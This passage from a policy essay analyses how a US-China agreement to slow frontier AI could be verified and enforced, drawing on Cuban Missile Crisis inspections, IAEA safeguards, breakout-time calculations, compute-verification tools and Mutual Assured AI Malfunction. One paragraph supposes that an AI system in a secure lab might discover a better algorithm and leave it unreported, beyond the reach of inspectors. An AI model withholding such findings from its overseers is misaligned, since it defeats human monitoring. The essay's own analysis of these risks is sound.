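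He suggests that a crisis like the one in 1962 might lead to the bargain. In his scenario, the United States learns that the Chinese company DeepSeek has a Mythos-level model and that Beijing is still checking it before release. The two governments then have perhaps two weeks to agree on limits for open-weight models. This emergency would be easier to manage than a runaway system, because China could stop it by telling one company not to publish.

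A public release is also easy to detect, unlike a secret training run. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, each leader would know at once that the other had cheated. But punishment would come too late to undo the damage, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. People regard nuclear non-proliferation as a success even though nine countries have the bomb, but an AI treaty would have failed completely if one of nine developers with a dangerous model published it.

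### Whether China would help to enforce it

China would have to give up more than the United States under such a ban. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, according to Hedlin, and Chinese companies produced 41% of the models that users download from Hugging Face, as The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) reports. On 16 July, China's Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched coding leaderboard within a day. The next day Xi urged a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", though he also warned about how fast AI was advancing, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

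China has announced draft export controls, which CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, interprets as a possible move away from open weights. If China is already worried about giving its best models away, it would give up less by accepting Mallaby's proposal than its past policy suggests.

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in President Joe Biden's National Security Council, debated the idea with Mallaby on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast. McGuire agrees that powerful open models are dangerous and that no government wants a freely available model that helps people make biological weapons. But he thinks China would co-operate on that danger, if at all, out of self-interest, so the United States need not offer it chips in return. He recalls that the United States quietly discussed with the Soviet Union the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, while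 the two competed on everything else.

This is a good objection to offering too much, but it leaves open how Washington would persuade Beijing to restrain a successful industry. McGuire's first answer is to hold China's AI back, since the best open models come from there. That would work for a while at most. He concedes that developers need less and less computing power to reach a given level of capability, and that a small model on a personal computer might one day have the capabilities that governments now fear. Inspectors can look for the large plants that uranium enrichment still requires, but they would have no comparable facility to look for if such a model ran on a laptop.

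The Washington Free Beacon rejects Mallaby's plan. It points out that four more countries have acquired the bomb since the NPT, and argues that American power did far more than the treaty to limit the spread. Allies went without nuclear weapons because they trusted the United States to defend them. Now that they are less sure, most South Koreans want their country to have its own bomb, and Japanese politicians openly discuss nuclear weapons.

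The count is slightly off, because Israel had built a bomb by 1967, before the treaty existed. All four countries stayed out of the treaty or left it. Their arsenals show that it could not stop states determined to build a bomb, but they are poor evidence of how it affected other countries. The argument about alliances is stronger, and Robichaud largely agrees with it. A country that gave up powerful open models would want help defending itself from hackers who still used them, and Mallaby says little about how his bargain would guarantee that help.

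The newspaper also thinks the ban comes too late, because Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight model to attack Taiwanese government websites. A ban on much more capable models could still be useful, but the attack suggests that some governments would see an advantage in keeping such tools available.

### The Baruch Plan and mutual vulnerability

In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would take over uranium production and all dangerous nuclear work, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union would have had to abandon its programme while waiting for the Americans to disarm, so it proposed banning the bombs first.

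Neither side conceded much, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb. A US intelligence report that year had judged mid-1953 the most likely date. Andrei Gromyko, who represented Moscow in the 1946 talks, later wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, because Stalin understood that President Harry Truman would not give up his.

In a 2025 report that Hatz summarises, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND contrast this failure with the NPT. They argue that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and saw a mutual interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what would make AI stable and why restraint would benefit them all.

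Comparing the Baruch Plan with the NPT cannot show that vulnerability made the difference, because the Baruch Plan required both leading powers to surrender the technology, while the NPT let them keep it. Stalin might have accepted something like the NPT in 1946 if it had recognised a future Soviet bomb. But the arms accords of 1972 support Boudreaux and his colleagues' argument about vulnerability, since they limited the leading powers' own forces and came after each side could destroy the other.

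The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limits before their arsenals were equal. In 1968 the United States had about three times as many warheads, but neither country could attack without expecting unbearable retaliation. Because of this, extra weapons brought less advantage, and each side gave up less by accepting a limit.

Hendrycks and colleagues' "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" would leave each government vulnerable to sabotage by the other. It works only if each government can find the other's critical data centres and attack them in time. A nuclear submarine can survive an attack and retaliate, but a country with much better AI might be able to block the sabotage meant to restrain it.

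Mallaby suggests that a somewhat stronger China might be stabilising, because the only country to use nuclear weapons did so while it had a monopoly. But that is a single case, and parity may work differently during a race. In a model by Stafford and colleagues, also covered in Hatz's review, closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. Two laboratories a month apart may each cut safety work to finish first, whereas two countries with secure arsenals can safely wait.

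AI could also make both countries vulnerable to an accident. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If both governments believed that superintelligence would probably do so, a lead in AI would lose its value, much as extra warheads did. By the 1960s, however, everyone knew from Hiroshima and years of testing what nuclear weapons could do. Singer (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* that the two governments cannot yet agree on AI's most serious risks.

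Both governments can already see that criminals might use AI to attack their banks and power grids. This shared danger is the closest match to the interest that produced the NPT, and it supports the kind of treaty Mallaby wants. But it gives neither government much reason to stop its own laboratories, which they would do only if both feared losing control of AI.

### Resentment of an unequal treaty

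China remembers the agreements that foreign powers forced on it from the 1840s, which it calls unequal treaties. In the 1960s it denounced the NPT as a superpower plot to preserve a nuclear monopoly. When it joined in 1992, the treaty already recognised it as one of the five states allowed to keep their nuclear weapons. McGuire says Chinese officials see arms control as a tool the Americans used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War.

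NIPP (2026), a publication of the hawkish National Institute for Public Policy, argues nearly the opposite: that Beijing strongly favours AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. Both accounts could be partly right if China opposes limits that would keep it behind but supports those that would slow the Americans. A treaty against the spread of AI would raise this problem less than a pause, because China would be among the privileged states. A pause that froze the current order would keep China in second place permanently, which Salib expects it to refuse.

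Joining the privileged group would hurt China politically. China presents itself as a champion of developing countries, and its AI plan calls on the West to share the technology with them, according to *MAD problem*. Helping the United States limit those countries' access to AI would be awkward.

The NPT gives countries outside the leading pair reason to be wary of a similar agreement on AI. India refused to sign, and its foreign minister Jaswant Singh later called the system "nuclear apartheid". Many members think the five nuclear-weapon states have broken their promise on disarmament. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. One of the works Hatz reviews warns that a club of technologically advanced states could deepen global inequality in AI as well.

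The club would have to offer outsiders something valuable. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz also reviews, would have members regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict what they supply to countries that stay out. Mallaby doubts that outsiders could resist, and recalls that the Biden administration pushed the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML into limiting its sales to China.

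Pressure may bring compliance, but it also gives governments a reason to want models nobody can take away. According to Mallaby, Washington told Anthropic in June not to provide Mythos to foreigners, and the company shut off access for everyone, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working. The NPT lets a country run a reactor on its own soil, but a country that rents AI from abroad could lose access overnight. Mallaby's local kill switches would give governments more control, though keeping copies of the models at those sites would
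create more places where someone could steal the weights.

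## Checking that the other side has stopped

When Khrushchev promised on 28 October 1962 to take his missiles out of Cuba, he also agreed that the United Nations could verify their removal. Fidel Castro, whom neither Khrushchev nor Kennedy had consulted, refused to let inspectors in. The UN secretary-general, U Thant, went to Havana and was assured that the missiles would leave within days, but he did not get permission to inspect, so the Americans had to find another way to verify the removal.

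### Counting missiles at sea

Kennedy suspended reconnaissance flights over Cuba while U Thant was negotiating. On 1 November six aircraft resumed the flights. According to the U.S. Navy's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*, their photographs showed that Soviet crews had dismantled, or were dismantling, every known medium-range missile site. The missiles were no longer at the sites, and nobody in Washington knew where they were.

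Moscow would allow inspections once its crews had removed the missiles, but Castro would not. The negotiators discussed having the Red Cross inspect ships bound for Cuba, but could not agree on who would pay to charter the vessels. The Soviet envoy, Vasily Kuznetsov, then offered to name the ships carrying the missiles home and let American warships come alongside to count the missiles. The United States accepted on 7 November, after six of the nine ships had sailed.

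The next day, the Soviet ships ignored the agreed route, and Admiral George Anderson, the head of the US Navy, told his fleet to stop waiting and find them. When the destroyer *Perry* caught up with the *Volgoles* and asked to see its missiles, the crew refused. Two American ships trailed it overnight, and in the morning the crew rolled back the canvas on one missile. Other ships cooperated too. Under the canvas the Americans saw large cylinders, at least one of them in a watertight seal, so they could only count objects of the right size and shape.

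Kuznetsov had said there were 42 missiles in Cuba. On 30 October the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had estimated 48 medium-range missiles and at least 24 longer-range ones. The navy could see that the declared missiles were leaving, but it couldn't prove that the Soviets had declared them all. Anderson expected the Soviets to leave some behind and keep building sites under better camouflage. In fact Kuznetsov's figure was accurate, and the longer-range missiles had never reached Cuba. Kennedy accepted the count. He lifted the quarantine on 20 November, after Khrushchev also agreed to withdraw his IL-28 bombers.

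The Americans missed the short-range nuclear weapons. Soviet documents that the National Security Archive (2013) published in English show that the cargo ship *Arkhangelsk* left Cuba on 1 December with 98 nuclear weapons aboard. Eighty were warheads for cruise missiles, 12 were for short-range Luna rockets and six were bombs for the IL-28s. US intelligence did not know what the ship was carrying. Its analysts had seen Luna launchers in photographs from 25 October but discounted the possibility that the island held nuclear warheads for them, and they mistook the cruise missiles for a conventional coastal-defence weapon. They also put the number of Soviet troops at about 10,000, when there were almost 43,000.

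Inspectors on the ground might not have found the warheads either. Khrushchev had sent Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet deputy premier, to placate Castro, and Mikoyan told Castro that even with inspectors it would be "practically impossible to find the warheads". Moscow had planned to leave these weapons in Cuba and train Cubans to use them. It changed its mind after Castro ordered his gunners to fire on low-flying American aircraft and Mikoyan concluded that such an ally was too unpredictable to have nuclear weapons. American monitoring played no part in their removal. Castro begged to keep them and suggested hiding them in caves.

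Supporters of a quick AI deal can fairly say that improvised checks were enough in 1962, because the missiles that threatened American cities were gone within weeks, without a treaty or inspectors in Cuba. People who want stronger verification can reply that the same checks missed 98 nuclear weapons. Counting the missiles worked because they were about 17 metres long and the Soviets wanted the Americans to see them leave. A secret AI project would be more like those 98 weapons, which were small enough to hide and which the Soviets did not want to declare.

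### How nuclear safeguards work

Anderson doubted that the Soviet declaration was complete, and the IAEA has the same difficulty with every country it inspects. Its inspectors can check that a declaration is accurate, but they also need a way to find what a government has left out. For its first two decades under the NPT, the agency concentrated on accuracy.

Each country under safeguards declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it, and it keeps records of every movement. Inspectors compare those records with what they can count, weigh and sample. They also put seals on containers and cameras in storage areas, so that anyone who removes material between visits is likely to leave a trace. The central calculation is a material balance:

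unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference between the amount of nuclear material in a plant's records and the amount measured should be zero, but it rarely is, because every measurement has some error. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%. Its books could be out by 80 kilograms without any theft. By the IAEA's standard that is enough for ten bombs, so inspectors at large plants can't rely on accounting alone.

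For each material, the agency sets an amount that it treats as enough for one bomb and a deadline for detecting that someone has diverted that much.

| Material | Amount treated as enough for one bomb | Target for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
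| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The deadlines roughly follow the time a government would need to turn each material into a weapon. Separated plutonium might take only days or weeks, while low-enriched uranium must first be enriched much further. The amounts allow for material lost in manufacture. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

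AI chips are in one way easier to account for than plutonium, since each chip is a separate object that can carry a serial number. But inspectors would have to check how the owner used each chip as well as where it was. Plutonium can't be used while it stays in a sealed container, whereas a chip can be used for a prohibited training run without ever leaving its rack.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

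Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and let the IAEA inspect its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Inspectors checked Iraq's declared uranium and found it in order. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret weapons programme. Iraqi engineers had been enriching uranium with huge electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had no right to enter.

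National intelligence agencies had done little better. American planners began the air war against Iraq with two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later identified more than twenty. An Iraqi defector's account of the electromagnets helped the inspectors work out what to look for.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. A country that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts and its fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. More than 140 countries have brought a protocol into force, but the NPT does not oblige its members to accept one.

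The same gap could appear in an AI agreement. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between research to improve AI, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland regards this as a foundation for almost any pacing agreement, but warns that a company could get round nearly any limit by doing the prohibited work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. Auditing declared data centres would be useful but, like the early inspections in Iraq, could miss work done at undeclared sites.

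Inspectors would also have less to find at a hidden AI site. Enriching uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify years later, but a forbidden training run leaves nothing comparable once the operator deletes the records. The finished model fits on a few disks that someone can carry away. Human sources would therefore be especially valuable. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes legal protection for whistleblowers among its four main approaches and says that developers' self-reports do not replace outside oversight.

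### Detection, response and breakout

Verification doesn't have to catch every violation immediately. It has to catch a serious one while other governments can still do something about it:

detection time + response time < breakout time

Breakout time is how long a violator needs, once it starts cheating, to gain the advantage the agreement was meant to deny it. To stop a violator in time, governments can find violations sooner, respond faster or make the violator's task take longer. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took the last approach. Before the deal, Iran needed an estimated two or three months to produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb. Limits on its centrifuges and uranium stockpile raised that to about a year.

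The most detailed attempt to do something similar for AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose leaders think superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would limit training by the number of floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or use more than 10²³ to train an existing model further. New training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would not.

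The ceiling is low. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation to train. Scher and his colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. Their draft also bans groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

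An example with illustrative assumptions shows how the breakout rule would apply. Suppose a dangerous system would take 10²⁷ operations to train with today's methods, and a government has hidden 100,000 H100s. Each chip can perform 990 trillion operations a second, but training usually achieves only part of that, say 40%. The run would take

10²⁷ ÷ (100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 25 million seconds,

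or about 292 days. If other governments needed four months to discover the site and three more to stop it, they would finish after about seven months, with more than two months to spare.

The margin would disappear if the violator already had a strong model, or stole one. It would then need only the further training that made the model dangerous, which might take a small fraction of the time. This is why the draft sets a stricter limit on further training of existing models. The margin also depends heavily on how many chips a country is allowed to own. Scher and his colleagues acknowledge that leaving existing chips in service may make breakout too quick. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the AI services that run on those chips. The draft keeps the chips and relies on strong monitoring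 and on governments being willing to act.

### When less compute is enough

Better algorithms shorten breakout time even if nobody acquires another chip. Scher and his colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a year later the 292-day run would take only 97 days, and governments that needed seven months to detect and stop it would be far too late.

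Smaller hidden sites would become dangerous too. With 10,000 chips, a tenth as many, the original run would take eight years. A run started two years later would take less than 11 months, and one started three years later would take less than four months.

| Start of the secret run | 100,000 hidden chips | 10,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 292 days | 8 years |
| In one year | 97 days | 2.7 years |
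| In two years | 32 days | 324 days |
| In three years | 11 days | 108 days |

Progress can also arrive in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed sevenfold. A similar discovery during the secret run would matter more than many months of careful inspections. Progress may also now be faster than the historical rate. If Amodei is right that AI research accelerated sharply in the summer of 2026, thresholds written in November 2025 are already looser than intended.

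The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. Scher and his colleagues dislike restricting research, but they argue that a limit on computation alone would eventually require governments to monitor ordinary home computers. Inspectors would interview researchers, encourage whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Scher and his colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research, so monitoring it is more feasible than it sounds. But these methods depend on the research being done by people. If an AI system discovered a better algorithm inside a secure laboratory, the discovery might go unreported, because the system would have no reason to inform a foreign government and the few people supervising it might all be loyal.

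The limit of 16 chips has a related weakness. Sixteen H100s would take five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so one group of that size is no great threat at first, but a thousand of them would be. The draft counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, even if they are in different buildings, but inspectors would still have to discover the connection.

### What governments could check

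*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a paper by twelve authors from the United States, China and elsewhere. The Safe AI Forum, which promotes international cooperation on AI safety, published it in November 2026. The paper proposes that negotiators turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check. It describes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary ways to check them. Inspections and audits fit most naturally under oversight, cryptographic methods under proof, and monitoring of chips and data centres under infrastructure.

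Some of these methods are already in use, and others barely exist outside laboratories.

| Method | What it can establish | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies and satellites | Location and rough size of large data centres | Small sites and the work chips are doing | In use |
| Chip sales and power use | Roughly how many chips a country has and how hard a site is running | Smuggled chips and private power supplies | Partly in use |
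| Inspectors at data centres | Number of chips and what staff say about their work | Undeclared sites and the computation itself | Possible soon after a deal |
| Records of computation | Whether samples of work match what the owner declared | Work on chips that nobody records | Pilot projects |
| Tamper-resistant hardware | Which software a chip ran | Older chips and secret flaws in the hardware | Basic versions on sale |
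| Cryptographic proofs | That a computation followed a rule, without revealing its contents | Computation that nobody submits for proof | Mostly research |

Satellites and other national technical means, the sensors and intercepts a state can use without another state's help, are best at finding large sites. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the 100,000 chips in the example would draw about 140 megawatts. A building that uses that much power needs heavy electrical equipment and a way to get rid of the heat. Ten thousand chips would need only 14 megawatts, about as much as a large factory, and their owner could put them inside one. Records of chip sales would help narrow the search only if they were good enough to show that chips were missing.

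AI Frontiers is confident that inspectors would catch a forbidden training run, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative cautions that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Both can be right. Inspectors could count chips, question engineers and notice that a supposed customer-service centre was full of researchers, but an operator with a believable cover story could run forbidden training in front of them.

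Inspectors could attach devices to the network cables between chips to record the traffic. They would then pick random samples, repeat the calculations on a computer they trusted and compare the results. If 1% of the recorded work is prohibited, and repeating a prohibited piece always exposes it, the probability of catching at least one in *n* samples is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 95% for 300 samples. Sampling can therefore take little computation, provided the record is complete. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* bases its design on such devices so that rival governments would not have to trust the same chips.

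Some recent Nvidia chips could help with verification inside the chip because they offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted and can certify which software is running. Lawfare describes this as probably good enough to begin with, and cites a pilot by OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. But its commercial designers did not build it to convince a hostile government. China would have to believe that an American company had left no back door in the hardware, and the United States would have the same worry about a chip from Huawei.

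In theory, cryptography could make that trust unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation followed an agreed rule without revealing anything else about it. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove facts about an AI system to outsiders without exposing its weights or data. So at least some Chinese experts are interested in this approach. But producing such proofs has usually taken far more computation than the work being verified, which makes them hard to use for frontier training.

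### Why a pause is easier to check than a speed limit

These tools work better for some promises than for others. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes between checking that monitored chips only run approved models (running a model is called inference) and checking that training stays within agreed limits. If a government says a data centre is only running an approved model, inspectors can give their own copy the same inputs and compare the outputs. Training is harder to check because it continually changes the model.

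Inference-only checks would support a complete pause in training, because any training at a monitored site would break the rules. A pacing agreement that allowed slower training, which Amodei and others who want to slow AI without stopping it would prefer, would be harder to verify.

Lui thinks inference-only checks are useful but would not put most of the effort into them. They would also do little to prevent recursive self-improvement, one of the main dangers, because much of the work that leads to it counts as inference. AI agents searching for better algorithms, for example, are running existing models. Inspectors could confirm that a laboratory was running only approved models and still miss that those models were designing their successor. To catch that, inspectors would need to know what the models were working on, which is closer to the breakdown of compute that Lifland wants companies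 to report.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* suggests checking narrower claims, for example that a laboratory's internal research uses only a model that has passed certain tests. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system to record and repeat computation on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing is letting a government-funded team attack its monitoring tools and publish the results, including failures. Both companies have an interest in showing that verification is feasible. One rack is tiny compared with a frontier data centre, and the hardest opponent would be a government with years to prepare.

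### When inspection helps an enemy

A country might reject inspections even if they worked perfectly. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman, who explained the NPT as collusion between the superpowers, found that the need for monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but whatever it reveals may also help a rival attack or overtake that state. They found evidence of this in Iraq after the Gulf War, in the competition between the great powers in the 1920s and 1930s, and in the Cold War. Iraq complained that UN inspectors were spying for the United States, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces.

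A simple model shows how the trade-off can prevent a deal. Let *m* be the chance that inspectors catch a violation. Cheating brings a state a gain of 6 if they miss it and a loss of 4 if they catch it, so the state complies only if

6(1 − *m*) − 4*m* < 0,

which means that *m* must be above 60%. Now suppose that the agreement is worth 5 to the state, but that the secrets inspectors learn cost it 10*m*. It will then accept inspections only if *m* is below 50%. No level of inspection is both strong enough for its rival and safe enough for the state itself. If a better tool halved what the inspectors learned, the state would accept any value of *m*, and every value above 60% would support a deal. The numbers are invented, but they show why technology that reveals less could be as valuable as technology that detects more.

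AI laboratories have a lot to lose from inspections. An inspector might copy a model's weights, and a single theft could give away a lead that took years to build. Records of a training run could reveal a better algorithm. Knowing exactly where a country keeps its best chips would help a rival sabotage them, although supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction might welcome that, since they want the threat of sabotage to deter countries from racing ahead.

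Soviet and American negotiators avoided part of the problem in 1972 by limiting missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite without admitting inspectors. A limit on large data centres could work similarly. But governments would still have to guess what went on inside, and their guesses would get worse as smaller sites became more capable.

Where inspectors must see more, they need tools that can check a claim without revealing the evidence behind it. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such a device for plutonium between 1996 and 2002. It measured a sealed container and showed only a yes or no on whether the contents had agreed properties, so inspectors would not learn the design of a warhead. They built prototypes but never put the system into use. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative think confidential computing can already do something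 similar, on a limited scale, for less sensitive AI work. They expect the most sensitive work to need serious investment in secure data centres.

### A quick deal or high assurance

Wildeford's case for signing with existing tools rather than waiting for better ones is strongest for a short agreement. In the example above, a violator with 100,000 hidden chips would have completed less than a third of its run when a three-month interim deal ended. Other governments might not have noticed, but the violator would not have broken out, though it would have a three-month head start on whatever came next.

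Relying on the same checks for a pause of several years would be reckless. A violator would have time to finish, and algorithmic progress would keep reducing the number of chips it needed. Higher assurance matters most to those who expect China to cheat, such as the National Institute for Public Policy. Scher and his colleagues expect each government to assume that the other has hidden chips, so they would not rely on owners to report their chips voluntarily.

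The longer governments wait for high assurance, the harder it will be for inspectors to trace chips, because more chips spread to more places every year. Advocates of high assurance sometimes understate this problem. MIRI's researchers recognise it and propose to build up to their full agreement in stages. The disagreement is therefore partly about when governments should accept serious restrictions. Starting with weak checks makes sense if a government can leave before a hidden violator gets far ahead, but less sense if signing means giving up a lead it could not recover.

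Both sides have reason to start work on the better tools now. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that early research and policy changes could reduce the cost of a later agreement and the security worries about it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures jointly. Joint work would be slower than each country developing its own devices, but officials are more likely to trust equipment that their own engineers have helped design and tried to break.

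The Threshold Test Ban Treaty suggests how long it can take to agree on verification and what can happen in the meantime. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty did not take effect until 1990, largely because of disputes over verification, but both countries said they would respect the limit. The Americans estimated the size of Soviet explosions from distant earthquake sensors. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused Moscow of probable violations, while many seismologists thought the government was overestimating the explosions because it had misjudged the rock at the Soviet test site. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, and the results supported the seismologists.

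## Punishing or stopping a state that breaks the agreement

Finding a violation does little good unless someone acts on it before the violator gets what it wants. In 1962 each side enforced the bargain itself. Kennedy kept the quarantine in place until Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his bombers as well as his missiles, and an invasion force stood ready in case he refused. Under the NPT, IAEA inspectors report violations to the agency's 35-government board. The board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, which can order every country to impose sanctions or can authorise force.

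The 1962 settlement was tested in September 1970, when American photographs showed the Soviet Union building what looked like a submarine base at Cienfuegos, on Cuba's southern coast. President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, warned the Soviet ambassador privately. Within about three weeks, Moscow had denied that it was building a base and reaffirmed the 1962 understanding, and the work stopped. Kissinger didn't have to persuade an agency or win a vote. But the Soviet Union could give up the base without losing much, and a country caught secretly training a frontier model might have far more to lose by stopping.

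### North Korea and the Security Council

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. It said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the IAEA's samples suggested it had done so several times. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's board reported the breach to the Security Council, which only called on North Korea to reconsider. China abstained even on this resolution and could have vetoed a stronger one.

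The United States then considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear site, but chose to negotiate with the country directly. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years and collapsed after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the treaty the next month.

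The IAEA board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February 2003, but the Council's members could not agree on even a statement. The Council imposed broad sanctions only in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. North Korea has tested five more bombs since. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed further sanctions, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the existing ones.

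The inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration within months, but the response failed because the governments that had to act disagreed about what to do. China, for example, feared that heavy pressure would bring down the government of North Korea, its neighbor.

A great power would be harder still to punish. A Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The UN Charter makes a country abstain on its own case when the Council is recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it is ordering sanctions or force. China or the United States could therefore lawfully veto its own punishment for breaking an AI agreement. The NPT mostly avoids this problem because it doesn't limit the five powers' arsenals, but an AI pause would have to restrain both China and the United States. Negotiators could create a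 new council in which the accused had no vote, but they would still need someone able to make either country obey it.

When the superpowers limited their own weapons, each could respond to the other's violations by complaining or by ceasing to comply itself. In 1983 the United States found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States could spend six years arguing because the radar did not threaten to decide the Cold War, but it might have less than six months to respond if the violation were a runaway advance in AI.

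### The logic of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Rivals who can't rely on a council might threaten to stop a violator themselves. The best-known version of this idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed in 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that no major power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance, or take a serious risk of losing control of a superintelligence. The threatened power would warn that it would disable the rival's project, and a government that expected this would not make the attempt.

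The threat works only under four conditions. Each government must be able to see roughly what the other's most advanced projects are doing. Both must understand which activities would bring a response. The government making the threat must be able to disable the other's project in time, and the other must believe that it can. Finally, the government that loses its project must accept the loss rather than go to war.

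Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain how governments could create these conditions. Governments would regularly discuss which projects alarm them, and respond to a dangerous one in small steps, giving the other side chances to back down. They would also avoid hardening their data centres so heavily that a rival saw it as preparation for a bid for dominance. Inspections would later replace some of the spying. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this arrangement to last for some years, until states can move to one that is easier to verify.

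The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would survive to retaliate. But MAIM relies on acting first. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

### Whether anyone could tell when to act

Wildeford, who later forecast a scramble for a deal, was an early critic of MAIM. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence stable. They think MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, visible preparations, certainty about who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. They doubt that it has the other three: the ability to retaliate after an attack, retaliation that would succeed, and reliable control of the weapons.

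Hendrycks and Khoja reply that several of these belong to deterrence by retaliation and don't matter here. A government that fears sabotage may hold back even if it would never learn who was responsible. This is a fair answer on attribution, but it does not help with red lines, because a government planning to act first has to decide when to do so.

A nuclear attack is easy to recognise, but AI improves gradually, and Wildeford and Delaney expect whoever is ahead to advance in steps too small to justify a response. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at the point where large numbers of AI systems do AI research without people, but laboratories could approach that point gradually too. By September 2026, Amodei was saying that AI's help in building its successors had drastically sped up progress, but no government had publicly treated this as grounds for sabotage.

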